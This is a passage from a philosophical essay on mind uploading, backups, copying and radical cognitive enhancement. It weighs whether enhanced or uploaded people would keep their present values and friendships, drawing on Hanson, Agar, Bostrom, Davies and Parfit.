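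She would also grow old sooner. Hanson expects uploads to become less flexible with experience, as people do, and to retire after about a century of subjective time. At a thousand times human speed, a century takes just over five weeks.

### Backups, courage and the fear of death

Aristotle's gods had no need for courage because nothing endangered them, and a backup would make an upload somewhat like them in this respect. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines an artificial person called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident. A week later, a new Shriya is restored from a five-month-old copy. The example applies equally well to uploads.

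Suppose a jump has a one in a thousand chance of killing her, and she would otherwise expect to live another 40 years. Without a backup, the jump shortens her life by about 15 days on average. With the backup, she loses less than four hours of memories on average. The jump now takes much less courage, though only her circumstances have changed. Her mind has no fewer limits than before, and if anything she remembers less, since every restoration wipes out some months of memories.

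An uploaded person with a backup would still need courage to face pain and loss. A backup doesn't make burning hurt less, and if she were restored from it, she would lose her memories of the months since it was made, which might be when she fell in love. She would probably still fear falling.

Restoring someone from a backup can also erase her memory of a promise. Schwitzgebel supposes that Shriya agreed in July, after her last backup, to give lectures in China. The restored Shriya doesn't remember agreeing and dreads the trip. Perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old, but maybe not if it is five years old. If the promise-keeper were restored on Thursday from a backup made the previous Sunday, her friend would remember a promise that she didn't. She could still take his word for it and keep the promise, and she probably would if she cared about him.

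Backups would also raise a question of fairness towards people who had none. Schwitzgebel asks whom firefighters should rescue if they can save either two ordinary humans or two people with backups from seven months ago. They should probably rescue the ordinary humans, since nobody can restore them. But if society always put irreplaceable people first, in hospitals as well as in fires, everyone with a backup would have fewer rights.

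### Making two of one person

In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that humans will remain special because nobody can copy or rewind them. He has never wanted to frame a picture made by AI, because he knew he could get a thousand others just as good with a few clicks. Similarly, it is unclear what it would mean to murder an AI if thousands of copies of it were on servers. An upload that anyone could copy would no longer be special in this way.

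Aaronson thinks copying a person may turn out to be impossible. The no-cloning theorem of quantum physics states that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If neurons and synapses contain everything that matters about a person, the theorem is irrelevant, because computers can copy that kind of information. But if the person's identity depends on the exact state of their molecules, no scan could capture it. Even then, a scan might produce a likeness close enough to preserve their values.

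The effect on love depends on what makes a loved one irreplaceable. Robert Nozick observed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people don't transfer their love to someone else with the same good qualities, or even better ones. Christopher Grau's "Love and History" (2010) links this to lovers' shared past, much as Kolodny does. A widower who met a stranger with his wife's face and sense of humour could reasonably say that she wasn't the woman he had spent his life with.

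He could not say this so easily about a copy. Suppose the promise-keeper, already an upload, is copied. Both uploads remember twenty years of friendship with the same man, and he has no reason to prefer either, so for now each could replace the other. But if one of them nursed him through an illness over the next year while the other moved away, he would have a different history with each, and he could value each friendship for that history.

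Copying does loosen one cognitive limit by letting people learn more about each other and about their own futures. In Hanson's account, uploads live alongside older copies of themselves, so they can see whether a marriage will work. They could also check a politician's secret reasons for going to war. A voter and a president would each put a copy of themselves in a sealed computer, where the president's copy would explain the reasons. The computer would then output only a yes or no from the voter's copy.

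Similarly, the promise-keeper's friend could ask to see how a hundred copies of her responded to Friday's invitation. He would then have less need to trust her, and she might resent being tested. If three of the copies went to the party, he would have to decide whether to hold that against her.

Hanson also expects uploads to make copies that last only a few hours. A plumber might split into a thousand copies each day, each of which does a two-hour job. One continues to the next day and remembers a life of leisure, while the other 999 end. Hanson compares these 999 to someone who takes a drug at a party knowing she will forget the evening. She could spend the last hour in terror of dying, but more likely she thinks she will be there tomorrow and just won't remember. Hanson predicts that uploads will think this way about ending because it helps them get along in a competitive world, whether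 or not it is correct. Copying would not give this attitude to anyone who lacked it. If someone rejected the party comparison, her short-lived copies would reject it too, and they would be frightened.

### Whether an upload would stay loyal

Once a person and her upload both exist, they can want different things. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, uses uploading as a model for building AI that shares its user's aims. Wyeth is confident in *weak upload sufficiency*, the claim that a typical upload would care at least a little about its original. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that an upload could serve its original's wishes almost perfectly, even if those wishes were only about the original's own welfare. Wyeth thinks this is roughly true of only some people.

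Whether an upload and its original want the same things depends largely on how many of the person's values are *indexical*, meaning that they refer to the person who holds them. If a woman wants to protect a forest, her upload will want to protect the same forest. But if she wants to keep her savings for herself, the upload, who also remembers earning them, will want them for herself. Suppose the savings are worth 10 to whoever has them, and the woman counts her own gains in full and other people's at a fifth. Because the upload copies this weighting exactly, each of them values keeping the savings at 10 and giving them to the other at 2, so they disagree about who should have them. Wyeth expects sentiment to resolve much of this conflict.

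Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, is much less hopeful. A person can have human desires without caring about other people's, as Stalin did. An accurate upload of a ruthless man would be ruthless too, presumably even towards the man it was copied from.

Loyalty might also fade with time. Wyeth expects an upload to drift from its original unless it keeps studying her. One commenter says their own values have changed in the past ten years, so a much faster copy would quickly diverge. Wyeth replies that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed, and finds it hard to imagine hating an earlier self enough to let him die. The commenter thinks this endorsement is mostly a tautology, since people judge the change by the values they ended up with, and adds that a five-year-old would want an adult to spend far more on sweets and toys. Wyeth answers that the adult still shares the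 five-year-old's wish to play with swords.

The reader is right that approval after the event is weak evidence. But weak upload sufficiency only requires the upload to keep some affection for her original, even if they no longer agree. People often feel this way about old friends whose politics they can no longer stand. The drift also isn't caused by losing cognitive limits, since the original's values would be changing too, only more slowly in calendar time.

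### One vote between them

Copying also makes it harder to be fair, because fairness often involves counting people. Suppose one of a village's 600 voters uploads herself and makes copies until there are a thousand of her. If every copy had a vote, she would win every election. Dearnaley proposes counting the original biological individual, so the thousand would share one vote, including the original if she survived the scan.

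This would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, but Dearnaley applies the same rule to human rights and moral worth, which is much harder to accept. Torturing one of the thousand copies would matter a thousandth as much as torturing anyone else, though the copy would suffer just as much. A shared vote would also represent the copies less well as they grew apart. After twenty years, one might be a tenant and another a landlord, wanting opposite things from the government.

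The copies could have exactly the same sense of fairness as their original, but giving everyone one vote still works badly when anyone can make a thousand voters in an afternoon. The rule works well when a new voter takes two parents and about 18 years to produce.

### Editing

Hanson assumes that nobody will know how to edit an upload. Its owner can copy it, erase it or change its speed, but can't combine one person's music with another's holiday memories. Dearnaley expects at least minor upgrades to be possible. A commenter on Wyeth's post imagines a company that builds minds with a working memory of a million items, where humans have about seven. An upload with that much working memory would have lost a cognitive limit in the full sense, and the earlier arguments about calculation and memory would apply to it.

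Editing could also change an upload's motives while leaving all her limits in place. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggests experimenting on an upload, with complete access to its emulated brain, until it is safer than an artificial mind would be, but admits that this is dystopian. An employer with the same access could remove an upload's wish for evenings off or her fear of deletion. She would then take risks that used to require courage, but it would be odd to call her brave when she had no fear to overcome.

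### Choosing whom to copy

Employers might not need to edit anyone if they could choose whom to copy. Hanson expects competition to leave most uploads as copies of the few hundred most productive humans. These humans would probably be clever and hard-working, and more often married and religious than other people, because those traits are associated with productivity now. Each might have millions or billions of copies, which would form what Hanson calls a clan. Members of a clan could trust one another more than relatives do today.

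Every member of a clan would have values that a human had before the scan, so step 4 would be false of each of them. But human values vary, and selection can pick out very unusual people. In a population of 8 billion, a trait found in one person in ten million is shared by 800 people, enough to supply all the originals Hanson's economy needs. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why most uploads wouldn't be copies of the most "robot-like" humans.

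Employers might also look for people who set few conditions. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of a book by Bostrom, thinks it would be easy to find people who would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about how their copies would live, such as egoists who didn't identify with their copies. But the copies would be egoists too and would care a great deal about how they lived, so an employer who chose them might regret it.

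Caplan also suspected that employers would use pain and hunger to make uploads work. Hanson replied, again on Econlib, that most people in history haven't been slaves, even when competition was strong, and that torture isn't known for producing good workers. If that is right, employers would do better to copy people who enjoy their jobs. Such people could be as kind as anyone else, though they might leave little time for friends.

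The uploads' values could keep changing after employers had made their choice. Hanson points out that when foragers took up farming, their culture changed what they valued, and farming societies had far more inequality, war and slavery. Farmers had the same kind of brain as foragers, with the same cognitive limits. Faithful uploads who worked almost all the time and lived among a million copies of themselves might change as much as the first farmers, even if nobody edited them.

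## Whether losing present values is a reason against enhancement

A forager who foresaw farming might have been appalled that many of her descendants would bow to landlords and spend their lives in the same few fields, though most of them would find this normal. Similarly, if an enhanced woman no longer cared about her old friends and was happy that way, it is unclear who would have lost anything. Under step 5 of the argument, the change is still a loss, and a reason for her not to be enhanced.

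### Agar's case

Agar defends this conclusion in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Agar has no objection to moderate enhancement, which might make someone as fast as Usain Bolt or as clever as Einstein, but opposes radical enhancement. The argument has four premises:

1. Some experiences and ways of living are valuable to humans, though they might have no value for another kind of being.
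2. People engage best with achievements close enough to their own abilities for them to imagine from the inside.
3. Radical enhancement would take a person out of that range, and she would stop caring about much of what she values now.
4. Someone deciding whether to change should judge by her present values, even if she would be glad of the change afterwards.

The film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* illustrates the first and last premises. Aliens replace humans with "pod people", who have no emotions and want above all to convert everyone else. As the philosopher Ben Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar doesn't think that a pod person's life is objectively bad, and pod people are satisfied with it. But a human would still be mistaken to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards. Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the murder pill for much the same reason.

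The second premise draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between *external* and *internal* goods, which John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) explains with chess. Prize money is an external good because it is only a result of playing well, while planning an attack is an internal good because a player enjoys it as part of playing. Agar thinks enhancement could bring people more external goods while depriving them of internal ones.

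One of Agar's examples, according to a review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is a marathon run in fifteen minutes, at an average of about 169 kilometres an hour. People watching an ordinary marathon know what tired legs feel like, so they can imagine being the leader even if they couldn't keep up with her, but nobody can imagine running at 169 kilometres an hour. Agar infers that such feats have little value for people as they are now. A 2014 post on Philosophical Disquisitions notes his concession that the feats might still have intrinsic value and that someone who became superhuman might find them thrilling.

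People admire some feats they can't imagine performing. Birdwatchers marvel that a godwit can fly from Alaska to New Zealand without landing, though they don't cheer for one godwit against another. So the second premise is plausible for sport, but it mainly concerns spectators, and a woman considering the upgrade would be in the runner's position.

Agar's chess example comes closer to the question of cognitive limits. A chip in a player's brain makes her unbeatable, so she no longer experiences slowly getting better. The reviewer in Progress Educational Trust's *Truly Human Enhancement* objects that she might still bring her own ingenuity to the game, and that the chip would have to simulate every possible game, which borders on fantasy. The second objection fails, because chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades without doing that. People still enjoy playing one another despite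 these programs. Seeing the best move at once herself would spoil chess for a player, just as most adults lose interest in noughts and crosses when they realize that neither player ever has to lose. The pleasure of chess therefore depends on limited computation, but a mind that had outgrown chess could look for a harder game.

### Friends and the conservative bias

It is harder to look for a better friend in the same spirit. Agar describes two ways radical cognitive enhancement could end a marriage. If only the wife is enhanced, she may find the couple's shared interests too simple and come to relate to her husband as an adult relates to a child. If both are enhanced, their new interests may diverge.

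Davies thinks Agar is too pessimistic about both couples. A woman who outgrows Bach will probably still like music, so if she and her husband met through music, they may go on sharing it. Clever people also enjoy simple things as long as they have something else to occupy them, and an unequal couple could still enjoy food, sex, travel and sport together. Marriages can survive one partner's dementia, though Davies admits that this comparison is imperfect, because a partner with dementia may need a carer and may not notice how unequal the marriage has become, while the husband in Agar's example probably would.

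Even so, Davies thinks the risk gives people some reason to refuse. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people should have a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Most people feel this way about their friends. On Cohen's view, they also have a reason not to destroy a beautiful statue, even if they could use the material to make a slightly better one.

Davies also describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years their marriage becomes an arrangement for winning votes, and they come to see their early love as naive. They changed gradually and have no regrets. But if they had foreseen the change at the start, they would have had strong reasons to prevent it. The example supports Agar's fourth premise without relying on science fiction.

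The example doesn't need Agar's first premise, since a cynical political marriage is still human. Davies makes the same point with a young radical who dreads becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father. Conversely, someone tormented by her emotions might lose little by becoming a pod person. The loss depends on how important a value is to the person who holds it, whether or not it is typical of the species. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, also doubts that a list of shared human values would help Agar much. People everywhere love their children and want their societies to survive, but beyond such basics they differ a great deal. Many resent growing old and forgetful, so human values can favour enhancement. Blackford adds that these values needn't include a wish to remain human.

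If the reason against enhancement is personal, a large enough benefit may outweigh it. Suppose a woman's marriage is worth 10 to her, and because of its history she would give it up only for something worth at least 20. An upgrade that ended the marriage and brought her 15 would be a mistake, but one that brought her 100 would not. Davies points out that the worry arises only when an enhancement is very powerful, which is also when its benefits are likely to be greatest. Some people would refuse however large the benefit, but others have less reason to refuse because they care less about their relationships or don't much like who they are.

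Davies also distinguishes between *indirect* and *direct* changes, which helps to show which upgrades to worry about. Petra wants to hunt Sumatran tigers. If she learns that it is illegal, she may give up the idea but still wish she could go, which is an indirect change. If she comes to see hunting as cruel and no longer wants to go, the change is direct. Agar predicts that people who had stopped ageing would avoid even a trip to the cinema, because an accident would deprive them of centuries of life. Davies replies that this would be an indirect change, because they would still love the people they had stopped going out with and would want to see them more the longer they stayed at home. Similarly, an upgraded woman who finds evenings with her old friend slow but wishes she didn't still has a motive to make the friendship work, which she would lack if the upgrade had made her stop caring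 about him.

Agar also worries that someone who accepts one upgrade because it makes her better off will have the same reason to accept the next, and will never settle down. Unenhanced adults change too, but their main commitments stay fairly stable for a long period. Davies compares the problem to walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better the further one goes. Some people might walk forever, but most would eventually stop, though they could give no special reason for choosing that spot. Agar would say that people should stop at the present human level. Davies agrees that a stable period is valuable but sees no reason why it has to come at that level.

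### Values that people may already have

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argues that becoming *posthuman*, his word for the result of radical enhancement, need not involve giving up one's present values. The argument relies on the philosopher David Lewis's *dispositional* theory of value, which holds that something is a value for a person if she would want to want it if she were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. This can include things she has never heard of. For example, a man who has heard only advertising jingles may value Bach in this sense, if he would love Bach after hearing enough of it. Some of the things posthumans enjoy could be values for people today in the same way.

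*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) gives several reasons for thinking that such values exist. Children can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and adults may likewise be unable to understand the value of emotions that no human brain can have. Talented musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music, which suggests that the rewards of ability don't run out near the top of the human range. Bostrom also imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and comes back to tell the others. It would be odd for them to assume that everything worth having was in their valley.

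Bostrom also answers the claim that people should stay as they are because of what is good for humans. A woman has a reason to sleep, but that isn't a reason to refuse an upgrade that would let her do without sleep, because her interest in sleeping depends on her needing it. To support step 5, a value must instead give her a reason to remain someone who cares about it. Bostrom accepts that some people have commitments of this kind. If a husband is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and she can't bear the thought of his becoming posthuman, then becoming posthuman may be bad for him. But Bostrom thinks most commitments could survive the change, and that a posthuman could often fulfil them better.

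This distinction fits the values in the earlier sections quite well. Checking references and asking for receipts are like sleep, since nobody would miss them in a world where nobody could cheat. Love for a particular friend is more like the husband's devotion, since the promise-keeper wants her friend to be happy even if she herself later stops wanting it.

The dispositional theory has a problem when getting to know something changes the person judging it. In Agar's objection, as reported in Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, a posthuman with a greatly improved sense of smell takes a refined pleasure in dog excrement. This doesn't mean that people value the smell now, or that parents should alter their children to enjoy it. The posthuman has new senses and tastes, unlike the man who discovers Bach with the ones he already has. Similarly, if an upgrade made the promise-keeper selfish,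 she would prefer outings without her friend, but this wouldn't show that she had preferred them all along. Bostrom's theory therefore works best for upgrades that let people appreciate more without changing their motives. Agar's premises 3 and 4 still apply to upgrades that replace those motives.

### The reversal test

People who oppose enhancement may simply be attached to what they are used to. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with much more reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite this as evidence of *status quo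 bias*, a mistaken preference for an option because it is the existing one, and propose a way to detect it.

Suppose someone thinks it would be bad, on the whole, if everyone's working memory held nine items instead of about seven. The test begins by asking whether five would be better. Nearly everybody would say no. If she agrees, she believes that seven is a *local optimum*, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. But most levels aren't local optima, and if evolution set this one for reasons that have little to do with how well people's lives go now, it would be a strange coincidence if it were also the best. So she has to explain what is special about seven. If she can't, she should suspect that she prefers it because she is used to it.

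Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations she might offer:

- *Evolution has already found the best level.* This may be true of the size of the heart, but modern life makes demands, such as reading and arithmetic, that life on the savanna didn't.
- *Changing would be too disruptive.* Schools would need new lessons and players would need harder games, but people would make these adjustments once and enjoy the benefits permanently.
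- *The risks are too great.* Nobody can foresee all the dangers of greater intelligence, but a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans couldn't have foreseen music or medicine either.
- *People have no duty to turn themselves into a different sort of person, even one with a better life.* But almost everyone agrees that it would be foolish to lower one's own intelligence by eating lead paint, so changes in intelligence can clearly be good or bad for the person who undergoes them.

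They also offer a stronger version, the *double reversal test*. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will reduce everyone's working memory from seven items to five. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently adds two, so everybody takes it and stays at seven. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and working memory will rise to nine unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. If it is good to let people reach nine, it should also be good to give them the treatment when nobody has poisoned the water.

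Both versions make a good case for nine items, but Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test is less conclusive when the change is very large. It would be surprising if the best level were exactly seven, but not if it were somewhere between seven and a million. A critic who thinks a million would be terrible can consistently accept nine, or even ninety. The poison story also becomes less convincing. If everyone were about to reach a million items and lose interest in their husbands and wives, it wouldn't be absurd to look for a way to stop it.

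The test is also weak when other things have adapted to the present level of a trait. Bostrom and Ord give the example of height. Making everybody four inches taller would probably do no good, and making everybody four inches shorter would be inconvenient, because people have built doorways, cars and beds to suit present heights. A critic of enhancement can argue that people's values fit their minds in a similar way. Jokes, songs and conversations suit people who can hold about seven things in mind, and friends enjoy one another partly because they think at roughly the same speed.

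Bostrom and Ord would presumably treat this as another temporary disruption, since people can write new songs just as they can build taller doorways. That is a good reply about songs, but a woman who has lost her oldest friend can't replace him by finding a new one. Suppose she refuses to exchange him for a slightly funnier man, and also for a slightly duller one. By the reasoning of the test, it would be a remarkable coincidence if he were exactly as funny as a friend should be. But she wants to keep him because of the twenty years they have spent together, not because she is mistaken about how funny he is.

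Bostrom and Ord allow for something like this. They describe another experiment, in which researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, and about 90% declined to swap. The students with mugs may have become attached to them, which needn't be irrational. The test is meant to detect a different error, misjudging which of two outcomes is better for people in general. It can therefore expose a bad argument that the world would be worse with cleverer people in it, but it can't show that a particular woman has no reason to keep what she loves.

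### Choosing without knowing

Vaccari raises a different objection to Bostrom, arguing that nobody can know enough about posthuman life to have a reason to want it. A posthuman future would result from countless separate decisions by people with different values, so nobody can say what they are agreeing to. Greater abilities also don't guarantee better lives. Vaccari borrows the example of Cynthia, who could have used her unusual empathy to be a kind social worker but instead uses it to sell retired people properties that don't exist. Vaccari concludes that posthumanity can't be a reason for anything because it is unknown.

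That claim is too strong. The woman choosing a restaurant in the section on boredom didn't know whether the new place deserved a 4 or a 9, and she still had a good reason to try it. But unlike someone considering radical enhancement, she knew the odds, and if she disliked the food she could go back to her usual restaurant the next night with the same tastes. Bostrom's sage was in a similar position, because he came down from the ridge still able to tell his neighbours, in terms they understood, what he had seen. If everyone who climbed the ridge came back with different desires, their enthusiasm would be much weaker evidence.

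In *Posthuman Life* (2014), David Roden argues that posthumans might think and experience the world so differently that humans couldn't work out their values in advance, and that the only way to find out would be to create posthumans or become one. This means that neither Bostrom nor someone who fears the unexplored territory can be sure whether it contains great goods. But the promise-keeper knows what her friendships are worth to her now, so she can be much more certain about the value of what she is risking than about what she might gain.

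Blackford thinks people cope with a milder form of this problem all the time. People who have a child or join the army know that the experience will change what they care about, and they do it anyway because their present values include some willingness to change. Societies' values change too, and if earlier generations had foreseen today's attitudes to sex, they might have prevented changes that many people are now glad of. This also counts against letting the forager veto farming.

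But Blackford sees an important difference between enhancement and parenthood. Someone who wants children can watch other parents, ask them questions and read their books. Nobody has undergone radical enhancement, so the first people to try it would have no one to ask. Blackford compares them to a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself", though their trip would be far riskier. Blackford therefore favours reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, and also thinks that no enhancement should weaken the sympathy that holds people together. That condition protects the part of Agar's case that matters most to the promise-keeper's friend.

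### A status above persons

The friend could have something to fear even if she still cared about him. *Moral status* determines how much a being's interests count and what others may do to it. A stone has none, while a mouse has enough that it is wrong to torture one for fun. Many people accept experiments on mice that could save human lives, but hardly anyone would accept such experiments on an unwilling person. In 2013 Agar argued that this progression probably doesn't end with persons, and that enhancement could produce "post-persons" with a higher status. Post-persons might then be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for important purposes, much as people now sacrifice mice. Agar concluded that it would be wrong to create them, because unenhanced people would bear the risk.

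The philosopher Allen Buchanan rejected the idea of a higher moral status in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009). He argued that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons and answer for what she does has full moral status, and being better at these things doesn't give her more, so a brilliant judge and a slow-witted clerk would have equal claims to a place in a lifeboat. Bostrom likewise assumed in his 2008 essay that humans and posthumans would have the same status, even if posthumans had much better lives.

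Agar replies that the judge and the clerk are too alike to settle the matter. A mouse can't understand what gives persons their special status, and humans may be just as unable to understand what would give post-persons theirs. That is possible, but acting on it means being guided by something nobody can describe, which is what Agar objects to in Bostrom. Agar can answer that it is more sensible to do this to avoid being sacrificed than to gain an unknown pleasure. Still, the steps in status from stone to mouse and from mouse to person are weak evidence that there is a third.

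Buchanan's more practical worry is that ordinary people could keep their moral status but lose some of their rights. Children count as much as adults, but adults don't let them vote or sign contracts because they can't yet handle the consequences. If enhanced people redesigned the law and the economy to suit their own abilities, they might restrict everyone else's rights for the same reason. An unenhanced person might, for example, need an enhanced person's signature to rent a van.

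## Gradual upgrading and the authority of the improved self

Children's growth is the best evidence that slow enhancement would be safe. A typical five-year-old can repeat about four digits after hearing them once, and a typical adult about seven. In between, the child learns to read and write, which lets her store information outside her head, and school improves her reasoning. The psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob concluded in 2018 that each extra year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points. Yet nobody thinks that growing up and going to school erase a child's values. At thirty she probably still loves her parents and gets angry when someone cheats. The gradualist argues that an adult's values should also be safe if she adds a little memory or speed at a time and approves of each step before taking it.

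Growing up does remove some values. A boy of six may care more about his stuffed rabbit than about anything else he owns, and ten years later it is in a cupboard. His parents don't mind, because they went through the same change and know roughly where it leads and that it will stop. His memory for digits will level off at about seven, while an upgraded mind's could reach seventy and then seven hundred. Childhood is good evidence about changes that billions of people have already gone through, but not about upgrades that go further.

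Writing is a closer parallel, because the first people who learned to read had no literate elders to show them where it led. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which an Egyptian king warns that writing will make people forgetful. Most people stopped memorising long poems, but they still had friends, and they still made promises even after they could write contracts. So a huge increase in stored information need not destroy such values. But writing didn't change the brain's drives or speed up its neurons, so it relaxed only one of the limits.

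### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

The gradualist reply also has a version for uploads, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with artificial ones until none of the originals are left. The brain has about 86 billion neurons. Replacing one every second would take about 2,700 years, so any practical version would have to replace them in batches. In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) imagines a patient who has 1% of her neurons replaced at each doctor's visit.

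If the new neurons do exactly what the old ones did, a functionalist would expect the patient's values to stay the same, whether the replacement took a hundred visits or one afternoon. People who prefer the slow method usually want to be sure of surviving. An excerpt in Nautilus from Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019) describes Jake Sullivan, a character in a novel who has his brain scanned so that he can live on in an android. After the scan, he realises that he is still the man with the brain tumour and that somebody else will enjoy the new body. Gradual replacement never produces a second person, and the patient follows an unbroken path through space and time from the first appointment to the last.

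Schneider still isn't reassured, because after a hundred visits the patient consists of entirely new material, just like a replica built all at once. Schneider thinks a replica clearly isn't the original person, since the original could have been left alive beside it. Yet the first visit surely doesn't kill the patient, and it would be absurd to claim that a particular later visit, such as the fifty-third, does.

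Derek Parfit worked through cases like this in "How We Are Not What We Believe", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace anything from none to all of his cells with exact duplicates. In the Combined Spectrum, each replacement makes him a little more like the film star Greta Garbo. Early on, he loses a few memories and starts to enjoy acting. At the far end, nothing of him is left, and the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that a few cells somewhere in the middle could determine whether he lives or dies.

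He concludes that in the middle cases the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer, and that someone who knew which cells the scientists had replaced, and with what effects, would know everything. *A Response* (Parfit, 1987) compares this with a club that stops meeting and restarts years later with the same name, the same rules and some of the same members. People can argue about whether it is the same club while agreeing on what happened.

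The Combined Spectrum is the better model of radical enhancement, because upgrades are meant to change how a mind works. If Parfit is right, the promise-keeper can ask how much of her would survive a long series of upgrades, instead of whether she would survive it. That question has an answer, because there is a fact about whether the final woman still cares about her friend, even if there is none about whether she is the same person.

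Parfit also points out that someone along the Combined Spectrum would be the first who didn't believe he was Parfit, and that his disbelief would prove nothing. The final woman's opinion of her own values deserves similar caution. She might sincerely report that she still cared about friendship, but mean something by "friendship" that the original woman wouldn't have recognised.

### Slow change and sudden change

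A post on a University of Oxford blog, *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, argues that improving slowly is better in itself because more thoughts, intentions and decisions connect the earlier person with the later one. It doesn't claim that effort is valuable, since making a task harder for no reason adds no value. A racist who comes to care about people of all races through years of experience and argument passes through many stages, each closely connected to the next. If he took a pill that had the same effect, he would pass through only a few. The post compares the sudden change to an early death and the gradual one to a long life, and suggests that emulations that improved themselves very quickly would suffer the same kind of loss.

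The argument has some force for the person who changes, but other people matter too. If the racist is an employer, he will keep turning away good applicants while he reflects, and they would presumably prefer him to take the pill.

For an upload, the number of stages also depends little on how much calendar time passes. Running at a thousand times human speed, she could do twenty years of reflection in about a week. The change would seem abrupt to her friends but not to her.

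Gradual change can lead a person to any values, good or bad. A man who becomes a racist through ten years of reading and conversation goes through as many connected stages as one who stops being a racist. This continuity makes it more plausible that he is the same person, but it doesn't protect his values.

### How small losses add up

Schneider imagines where a series of modest enhancements might lead. In 2025 you buy an internet connection for your retina and then some extra circuits for your working memory. By 2040 you have extended your lifespan. By 2060 unenhanced people seem intellectually disabled to you and you have little in common with them, though you support their right to stay as they are. By 2600 the only difference between you and a superintelligent machine is that you were once human. Schneider uses the story to ask whether you would still exist. Whatever the answer, your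 friendships with unenhanced people have clearly changed by 2060.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any large step. Suppose a woman's values settle a thousand possible choices, such as whether to keep a promise when a better invitation arrives. Each upgrade leaves 99% of her remaining original answers unchanged. After one upgrade she would still give 990 of her original answers, and after two about 980. After 69 upgrades she would give only half of them, and after a hundred,

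$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so she would make nearly two-thirds of the choices differently.

The 99% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that every value is equally at risk and that no upgrade ever restores one. A woman might instead lose her taste in music and keep her love for her children, or a single upgrade might remove a value that many others depend on. But even if each step kept 99.9%, a thousand steps would have about the same effect as a hundred at 99%.

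### Why approval doesn't carry over

Schneider retells an example that Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, published in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If being the same person meant having the same memories, the general would be the same person as the officer, and the officer the same person as the boy, but the general wouldn't be the same person as the boy. That is impossible, so Reid concluded that memory doesn't make someone the same person.

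Similarly, each stage can approve of the next without the first approving of the last, but here the result involves no contradiction. The boy might be glad to become the officer, and the officer glad to become the general, although the boy would be horrified by the general.

One reason is that a small change in someone's values hardly matters by her own standards. Suppose the promise-keeper counts her friend's good as highly as her own, and an upgrade would lower its weight from 1 to 0.99. She would then choose differently only where the options were almost tied. If she could have 9.95 points of benefit for herself or 10 for him, she would now take the 9.95, which loses just 0.05 by her old standards. If the weight fell to 0.5, she would take 6 for herself over 10 for him, which loses 4. Doubling the drift roughly doubles both the number of choices that change and the average loss in each,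 so the total loss goes up about fourfold.

Suppose, then, that *n* upgrades' worth of drift has a total cost of *n*² points by her original standards, and that each upgrade also brings her 5 points of things she wants already, such as better health. By those standards, the whole series is worth

$$5n - n^2$$

Two or three upgrades gain her 6 points in total, five gain her nothing, and a hundred lose her 9,500. But each new self starts from her own values, so she considers only the next upgrade, which seems to offer 5 points for a loss of 1. Each self therefore accepts without having miscalculated.

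If the original woman can foresee all this and can't stop her later selves from continuing, she should refuse even the first upgrade, though that upgrade would be good for her if it were the last. She has to judge the series as a whole rather than approve each step separately.

### Stopping the loss

She could take the first few upgrades safely if she could bind herself to stop. She might also let a trustee compare each new self with the original, instead of with the self before. Another option is to undo some of the change after each upgrade. Using the same invented numbers as before, these methods work much better than simply going more slowly:

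| Method | Original values left after 100 upgrades | After 500 upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Each upgrade keeps 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Each upgrade keeps 99.5% | 61% | 8% |
| Each keeps 99%, then she restores a tenth of everything lost so far | 92% | 92% |
| Each keeps 99%, but the trustee refuses any that would leave less than 90% | 90% | 90% |

The trustee stops her after the tenth upgrade. Someone applying the reversal test would ask what is so special about ten. She can answer as Parfit does about heaps of sand. He says people can set the minimum for a heap at ten grains without believing that nine are deeply different. Likewise, she has to choose a stopping point if there is no natural one.

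Making each upgrade reversible seems safer still, but a later self who likes her new values won't want to go back. It would be better if the upgrade wore off unless she renewed it. Dearnaley mentions changes that people might maintain with a monthly pill, so that the changes would wear off if civilisation collapsed and they had to live as hunter-gatherers again. A woman on such a pill would regularly get her old mind back and could decide whether to resume. But with her old memory she might not be able to follow her thoughts from the day before, so she would have little basis for deciding.

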